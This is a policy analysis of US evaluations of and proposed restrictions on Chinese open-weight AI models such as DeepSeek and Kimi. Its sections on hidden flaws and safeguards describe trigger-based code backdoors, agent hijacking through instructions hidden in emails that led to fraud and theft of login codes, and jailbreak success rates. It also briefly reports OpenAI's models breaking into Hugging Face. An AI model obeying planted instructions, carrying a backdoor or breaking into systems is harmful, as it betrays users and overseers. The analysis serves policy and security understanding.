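CAISI's later work is hard to dismiss as propaganda. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an advance on earlier open-weight models. Kimi solved 56.2 per cent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 42.6 per cent for gpt-oss and 63.0 per cent for GPT-5. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, gpt-oss scored 49.5 per cent and Kimi 40.0. CAISI also reported that few people had adopted Kimi, which a month after release had less than 5 per cent as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age.

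The findings on cost changed too. NIST's May 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. NIST would have had no reason to publicise this result if it were determined to disparage Chinese models.

The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used a method from school examinations, scoring each model for ability, like a student, and each task for difficulty, like an exam question. A model has an even chance of solving a task when the two scores match, and a better chance as its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Every 200 extra points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has more than ten times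 V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The British AI Security Institute's estimate that V4 Pro lags by five months covers only short hacking tasks, so it doesn't conflict with CAISI's figure.

### Censorship and bias

Chinese law requires AI services to avoid content that the government forbids, and training can build that avoidance into a model's weights. On one set of political questions in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn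 Researchers*), so a filter on DeepSeek's app could not have produced this bias.

The difference between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone who tests a model only in English can therefore miss most of its censorship. These percentages are not comparable with DeepSeek's, because CAISI had expanded its questions since September.

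How much this bias matters depends on what the model is used for. A programmer who uses Kimi to fix a payroll system may never run into it, but a school or newspaper that uses it to summarise Chinese history will. The bias also affects topics other than China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, as the former official noted in Just Security.

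Users can retrain an open-weight model to reduce its censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Only DeepSeek could have done this if R1's weights had been closed. But most users will not retrain a model, and a correction that targets well-known subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre may leave less obvious distortions in place.

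### Hidden flaws and hijacked agents

A backdoor is behaviour that a model's maker trains into the weights and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The maker could, for example, train a model to write sound code for most people but flawed code for a defence contractor. The backdoor would work in a downloaded copy, even without an internet connection.

As Hartford emphasised, CAISI's 2025 evaluation contains no evidence that DeepSeek did this. He also argued that weights are only data and do what the user tells them to, but this argument is much weaker. In January 2024 Anthropic and its collaborators published an experiment in which they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that someone could build a backdoor that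 ordinary testing would miss, but not that any Chinese company has.

The closest thing to evidence about a real model is a finding by the security company CrowdStrike, which Just Security cites. When a request to DeepSeek's R1 mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the likelihood of severe security flaws in its code rose by as much as half, so a normal rate of 20%, for example, would rise to as much as 30%. This may be an accident, because training a model to treat certain subjects as forbidden could also make it perform worse when they come up. An accidental flaw is as dangerous as a deliberate one to a company that uses the code, but it would not show that DeepSeek intended sabotage.

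CAISI found that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

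This is a good reason to keep such an agent away from sensitive systems, wherever the agent runs. But the weakness is evidence of poor security, not hostile intent, and a better-trained Chinese model could avoid it.

### Weak safeguards

CAISI also tried jailbreaking the models, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its training to refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

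The gap is large, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 private, so CAISI presumably had to use their services, which can include filters that the weights alone lack. The result also matters less for a downloaded model, because a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards. CAISI acknowledged in a later evaluation of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that people who host open weights themselves can get around any safeguards (NIST (2026)).

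People can remove the safeguards from American open weights too, as the uncensored copies of gpt-oss showed. Misuse may be a reason to worry about very capable open weights from any country, but it doesn't justify forbidding V4 Pro while allowing an equally capable American model.

### Dependence on a rival

A government or company that relies on DeepSeek's own service could lose access in a crisis. Nobody can remotely switch off downloaded weights, so users who run the model themselves depend on DeepSeek only for future versions. If American developers build products around Chinese models and Beijing then orders its companies to stop publishing them, those developers will have to manage with ageing models or switch.

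Some Western companies and researchers do depend on Chinese open-weight models. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged using one of Moonshot's models as a base for its latest product. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, argued against restrictions in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He wrote that Western researchers and small companies had no immediate substitute for Chinese open weights, and that a new American model would need at least six months to gain wide use.

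Lambert's point counts against a sudden ban, which would immediately cause the loss that officials fear China might cause later. It also supports funding American open models, which would reduce the dependence without taking anything away from users. For a buyer in Europe or India, the alternative to a Chinese model may be a closed American one, and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that Washington can interrupt access to those too.

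### The distillation accusations

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI began privately raising concerns that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It renewed the accusation in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Published reports on the memo describe these methods but do not give the number of exchanges.

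Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. It said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, request details and signs of the infrastructure used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

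Outsiders could not inspect the logs behind these claims, but Lambert estimated whether the exchanges were numerous enough to matter in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. For comparison, one of the datasets Ai2 used to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model had 20 billion. Lambert concluded that MiniMax and Moonshot could have improved their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's share, under 1 per cent of the exchanges, had a negligible effect at most. Anthropic nevertheless listed DeepSeek first, which Lambert attributed to DeepSeek's fame.

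DeepSeek had already responded to the earlier suspicion. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add such text intentionally. But this statement concerns the first stage of training, and Lambert says developers use distillation mostly in later stages. China's Foreign Ministry called the American accusations groundless.

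The White House backed the accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, acknowledged that the debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted companies and that the public record did not show how much any Chinese lab depended on distillation.

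Anthropic argued that distillation is a safety problem because a copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards, and the danger multiplies if the copier publishes the weights. This is plausible, but a lab that trained a model without copying anything could leave out the safeguards too. Distillation is also common in America. When Elon Musk was asked at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." Lambert thinks that the fake accounts and jailbreaks are the real offence and that people should call them abuse. He fears that lawmakers will otherwise write rules that catch students and startups who use distillation legitimately.

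### Device bans, bills and the White House memo

The first official response was narrow. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. Australia banned it from government devices. These measures are proportionate to the risk from the app and don't restrict private users.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. TechInformed reported that it would stop Americans from downloading models like R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. In IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face $1M Fine or 20 Years in Prison*, Ben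 Brooks, then a fellow at Harvard, called the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI" so far.

A student who runs R1 on a laptop with no internet connection sends no data to China, yet on that reading the bill would have treated the download as a serious crime. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, called DeepSeek "data-harvesting" and "low-cost" in the same phrase and mentioned the fall in American technology stocks, but only the data harvesting is a security problem.

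The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, was more limited. It would require a federal procurement council to list AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar federal agencies from buying or using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Because the list would depend on who developed a system, the ban would probably cover a copy on an agency's own servers as well as the developer's app. That is stricter than the privacy risk requires, but it makes sense if the worry is a hidden backdoor. Private companies and individuals could still use Chinese models.

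By 2026 Washington had shifted its attention to distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April, would have the government publish a list of foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models, and would let the president freeze their assets. In his memo the next day, Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways of punishing offenders. As The Next Web pointed out, the memo was a non-binding policy statement, and the government announced no sanctions with it. In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect American models from Chinese distillation (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*).

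None of these distillation measures banned open weights. But freezing a company's assets would affect payments and licences, and the article in Just Security warned that this would raise hard questions for American firms that had built products on Chinese weights. Lambert feared that such legal uncertainty could amount to a ban in practice.

### What export controls can do

Export controls govern what leaves a country, so American ones don't stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, but they can stop an American company from giving foreigners access to a model it hosts. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an order required a licence to provide them to any foreign person, because it could not check every user's nationality. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts such hosted models with published weights, which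 their developer no longer controls. It argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Advanced chips are the most obvious chokepoint. Restricting them can slow the training of new Chinese models, though it can't withdraw those already released. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so Chinese progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed. This argument supports a policy Anthropic has long favored, but Lambert, who is on the other side of the dispute, also thinks that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to police distillation. The government did not follow this logic consistently, since Trump moved at the end of 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

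The government could also restrict Chinese models through hosting companies, though it would need a different law. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign technology that it considers a security risk, and it used that power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could similarly forbid American companies to host Chinese models. A ban would have a large effect even though the weights would still be available, because most people don't own the hardware to run the biggest models. CAISI used data-centre chips in the cloud to test V4 Pro.

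### Protection for companies or for the country?

Critics in both countries think the security language hides a commercial purpose. Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's real offence was threatening companies that sell access to AI at premium prices. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Washington wanted to keep the competitive order in advanced AI aligned with American interests. The documents partly support them. Lutnick presented a security evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the April memo as the first major American response to complaints from Silicon Valley companies. Free Chinese models do threaten the income of OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied much of the public evidence about distillation.

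But the government also had its own reasons. The House committee could see where the app sent its data without OpenAI's help. The government did not always do what the closed labs wanted, either. Trump loosened chip controls although Anthropic wanted them tightened.

The strongest security argument is that a government should not let a model from a rival state write code for its weapons or run its power grid, because the model's makers may have to obey that state and no test can reliably find a well-hidden trigger. Chinese officials would have the same reason to keep American models out of their military networks. The argument would still hold if no American company sold AI, and it applies to downloaded weights as well as hosted services. It justifies keeping Chinese models out of the most sensitive systems but gives little reason to stop a university or a small business from using them.

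It is hard to decide where to draw the line, because code that a startup writes today may later end up with a defence contractor. The former official in Just Security wants the government to set standards that any model, open or closed, American or foreign, could try to pass, and estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. He expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Such standards would give Chinese developers a reason to fix weaknesses such as susceptibility to agent hijacking, and the tests would show whether American open-weight models do any better.

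## What happened when Washington considered restricting Chinese models in July 2026?

For about two weeks in July 2026, the Trump administration seriously considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, then backed away. The episode is the closest there has been to a test of the claim that closed labs lobby against open weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain from the restrictions and journalists were asking who wanted them. Anonymous officials told reporters that both companies had pushed for action against Chinese models. In public, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive opposed a ban. Both accounts may be true, because a government can hurt a Chinese developer without banning open weights.

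### Kimi K3

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that independent testers ranked the model second or third in the world overall and first for coding the visible parts of websites. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027.

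Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. The joint British and American assessment, published on 23 July, found K3 well below those models at hacking.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that one stated aim of a ban was to prevent a crippling cyberattack. On the evidence available that month, K3 threatened the closed labs' prices more than it threatened computer security. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome".

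### The measures officials had considered

Officials already had a list of ideas from 2025. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four of them, citing unnamed people close to the administration.

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory about the threat from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' models but not banned them from doing so. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Commerce had also circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese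 open-weight models.

Colleagues who opposed heavy regulation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials who worried more about national security had gained influence. The New York Times reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had spent weeks debating what to do. According to The Decoder's summary, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, five people told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

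Axios's source said that putting a lab on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to its models without a licence. But the list is an export control, so it would not by itself stop anyone from downloading weights that are already public. A listing would probably discourage companies from using the models by making their lawyers worry about the legal risk.

The hosting order could have removed Chinese models from American clouds while letting the government truthfully say it had not banned them. Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden backdoor, so no company could honestly guarantee the security of any model, Chinese or American. Few companies would have accepted unlimited liability for a model they had not built.

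Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios's questions. But on 22 July Bessent confirmed part of the account, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that copied American models on an industrial scale.

### The claim that Moonshot copied Fable

Bessent was supporting Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had written on X that day that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models so as to avoid detection. The State Department had already named Moonshot in an April cable about Chinese copying, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ (2026).

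CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The Commerce Department confirmed that it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips. But an official told The Information that talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

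Several experts doubted that distillation could explain K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, noted that Fable had been on public sale only since 1 July. He thought two weeks was far too short to collect enough data, train a model and release it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). This is a good argument that Fable's answers do not account for most of K3's ability, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. Fable had also been available briefly in June, before the government forced it offline, and labs mostly use distillation late in training.

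Nathan Lambert argued that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and labs rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. He said that if copying answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by distilling it.

The most significant doubt came from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". Ball is critical of open weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that, in a post about K3, he warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Saying that Moonshot had simply stolen its results would also have suited his employer.

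China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry gave no more evidence than Kratsios had. Mowshowitz's description of K3 as "somewhat distilled" is probably about right, but the specific claim about Fable is still unproven.

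The accusation of illicit distillation still gave the administration a reason to punish particular Chinese companies while praising openness. In the post making the accusation, Kratsios also endorsed open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, publicly thanked him and called illicit distillation "industrial espionage". Anthropic thus welcomed a charge that could have led to sanctions on an open-weight competitor, though Heck's reply, as SiliconANGLE quoted it, did not ask for sanctions.

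### The letter of 24 July

Two days later, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir. Hugging Face, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs signed, as did companies that sell products built on AI, such as Perplexity, Replit, Box and ServiceNow. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the security company CrowdStrike, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in open weights.

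Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that organisations should be able to use cheap, specialised models for routine work and pay for the most advanced ones only when a problem requires them. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

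They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' models. They added that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

An incident that month supported the point about defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. Closed labs could reduce the problem by giving trusted investigators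 a less restricted model, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive logs to another company.

The letter is weaker on timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they also acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights. If a model proves dangerous only after release, a rule that requires demonstrated harm will come too late for that model.

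Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. A company could therefore sign it and still want the government to sanction Moonshot.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. On 23 July, journalists had asked Greg Brockman about a ban. He said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose the ban. Forlini suspected that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies could sell, which would give a closed lab a self-interested reason to oppose restrictions. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol.

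Companies kept signing. PPC Land counted 77 signatories around 28 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. By 8 September the list had more than 270 names and Microsoft had stopped adding to it.

### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, Dario Amodei explained why in a post on Anthropic's website and wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. As far as the public record shows, this is true. Even his 2023 Senate testimony, which was critical of open-weight models, did not call for a ban.

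Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thought it irrelevant whether such a model had open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. To a lesser degree, he feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse a powerful model, or that the model itself would behave dangerously. He thought open weights might well be riskier than closed ones in these cases. But he wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

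He then acknowledged the critics' point that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said this had never been his goal. The admission counts in his favour, because he was rejecting a measure that would have helped his company. It would have counted for more a week earlier, because by 27 July most of the industry had opposed a ban and supporting one would have hurt Anthropic.

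His argument also fits a ban on using Chinese models better than a ban on hosting them. A hosting ban might inconvenience criminals who lack the hardware to run K3, at least until they found a cloud outside the United States. Amodei did not make this point, though someone looking for a safety argument to justify restrictions could have.

Instead, he supported three measures:

- The government should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
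- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which in his view lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release, with exemptions for the less capable models that startups and universities make.

Amodei added that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so was in its own interest. He said that testing, rather than prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are riskier. He also pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. A company that wanted only to get rid of such models would have little reason to do this research.

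Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed two claims he attributed to it, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But the signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they never compared the benefit to defenders with the benefit to attackers.

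The two sides were also thinking of different dangers. The letter gives the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find flaws. Amodei's example is biology, where he feared that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine would take years. Both could be right, and if so, the sensible policy would depend on what a particular model can do.

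### Would his measures ruin open models?

Masnick replied on the blog Techdirt (2026) on 29 July, in an article whose title accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He granted that chip controls were not aimed at a business model and that the testing would apply to Anthropic's own Claude. He objected mainly to the crackdown on distillation. He argued that testing would catch a dangerous capability however a model had acquired it, so punishing distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hobbles cheaper competitors.

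That is not a strong objection, because Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to keep the Chinese state from overtaking America, rather than to prevent misuse. Testing cannot help with that, because an army will not submit a secret model for inspection. Masnick also called the Nvidia letter "exactly correct", but its signatories accept targeted action against unlawful copying, which Amodei said was the same measure he had proposed.

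Amodei's argument depends on distillation being important to Chinese progress, which Hancock, Lambert and Ball all doubted in the case of K3. If they are right, a crackdown would do little for national security, but it would also do little harm to open models. Masnick therefore cannot easily dismiss the accusation against Moonshot as exaggerated and also treat distillation as essential to good open models.

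His title is closest to the truth for Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips and less access to American models' answers, and would have to pass a test. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, users everywhere would probably get weaker models or get them later. Meta and Mistral would lose nothing from the chip controls and little from action against fake accounts. They would have to pass the tests if their models were capable enough, and Masnick warned that compulsory testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. How much of a barrier that would be depends on where the government sets the thresholds and what happens to a model that fails, neither of which Amodei specifies in his post.

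Masnick also thought Amodei had given little evidence for treating AI differently from other software, where openness has historically led to faster fixes. That history is more relevant to hacking than to biology.

In discussing motive, The Next Web wrote that Anthropic was the only company in the dispute that had suffered direct commercial harm, since Moonshot had allegedly copied its model. It added that this did not make the safety case wrong.

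### What OpenAI and Anthropic told officials

The claims about private lobbying are more serious than anything in Amodei's post, and nearly all of them come from anonymous sources. The Information reported one set of them in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. Axios reported Brockman's denial in *White House draws new AI line on China*.

| Claim about the labs | Who made it | What the companies said publicly |
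|---|---|---|
| They "or their allies" suggest banning open models every three to five months | One unnamed person close to the administration, to Axios | Amodei says Anthropic never advocated a ban. Brockman says he took part in no talks with officials about banning Chinese open models |
| They pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals | The New York Times, citing mostly unnamed officials, according to The Decoder | OpenAI says Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment |
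| They raised alarms about Chinese open models and wanted competitors' models reviewed too | Unnamed people, to The Information | Amodei supports testing all sufficiently capable models |
| They want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" | David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, by name | The same denials |

The first claim has attracted the most attention but has the least evidence. It comes from one person, who named no company, and "allies" could mean an investor or a think tank. Uren repeated it on Lawfare, but he was citing Axios, so there is still only one source.

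The New York Times had more evidence, citing more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. The Decoder's summary does not make clear how many described the labs' role, or what the labs had asked for. Some of the industry sources may have worked for competitors, since executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were organising the opposition. The newspaper also has a copyright lawsuit pending against OpenAI and Microsoft. An earlier Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, likewise described OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models, and noted that OpenAI had signed the letter anyway.

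The companies' statements do not contradict this. Brockman spoke only about himself and only about a ban. Amodei rejected bans but asked for "policy interventions" against distillation, and the body of his post does not say whether those should include sanctions on companies like Moonshot. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness", but a reason for a framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. The same Axios article, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights, and noted that OpenAI had not explained how its framework would apply to open weights.

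Both companies therefore probably encouraged officials to act against Chinese developers. OpenAI had done so in writing in March 2025, and Anthropic publicly welcomed Kratsios's accusation. There is much less evidence that either company asked for a general ban on open weights. Sacks is the only named source for that claim, and he described what the labs wanted but did not mention any request they had made.

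The third claim is the least damaging. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted government reviews to cover Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, as well as themselves. That matches what Amodei openly supports. Some of those rivals preferred that officials review only OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have served the rivals' own interests just as well.

### What the government did

The administration shelved the restrictions. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that officials did so after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. Diplomacy may also have contributed, because Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and people in the industry expected no tough measures before then.

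On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. The order lets the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before launch. Fortune (2026) wrote that officials did not disclose the framework's contents. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

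Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July. Nobody has published the edits, so it is unclear whether the labs asked for open models to be included and were refused, or never asked. Either way, the closed labs face a review process that open developers do not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

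Moonshot was still publishing models in the autumn, and Raschka's December comparison of open and closed models included Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had turned to Congress, but neither Lehane's September appeal nor Anthropic's draft bill singled out open weights for restriction.

However, Axios noted in August that the trade blacklist, the advisory, the supply-chain powers and the order on hosting were all still available to the administration. None of them needs a new law, so officials were able to revive the 2025 list within days of K3's announcement and could do so again after the next Chinese model.

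## Did the frontier AI rules burden open-source and startup developers?

As far as anyone can tell, the frontier AI rules that governments drafted from 2023 to 2025 have burdened open developers little and ordinary startups hardly at all, mainly because they apply to models that take enormous amounts of computation to train. Europe is the main exception, because its threshold was low enough that Meta had crossed it with an open-weight model before the law took effect. California's SB 1047, the bill that open developers had most reason to fear, never became law. The 2023 to 2025 rules are a better test of how safety rules affect open developers than the restrictions that Washington considered in July 2026, which nobody had to obey.

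### Which models the thresholds catch

Most of the rules rely on compute thresholds. The rule of thumb that put Llama 2 above the Center for AI Safety's proposed limit works here too, with a refinement for models that use only some of their parameters at a time:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

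Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put V3 above the European threshold, along with Llama.

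DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 with comparatively little extra training, so R1, the open-weight model that most alarmed Washington in January 2025, was below every threshold in the table. This supports the claim that the rules spared open developers, but it also suggests that training compute is a poor guide to which models governments will worry about.

| Rule | Threshold for the main duties | What happened to it |
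|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties began in August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 1047, final text | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
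| New York RAISE Act, as signed with agreed amendments | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

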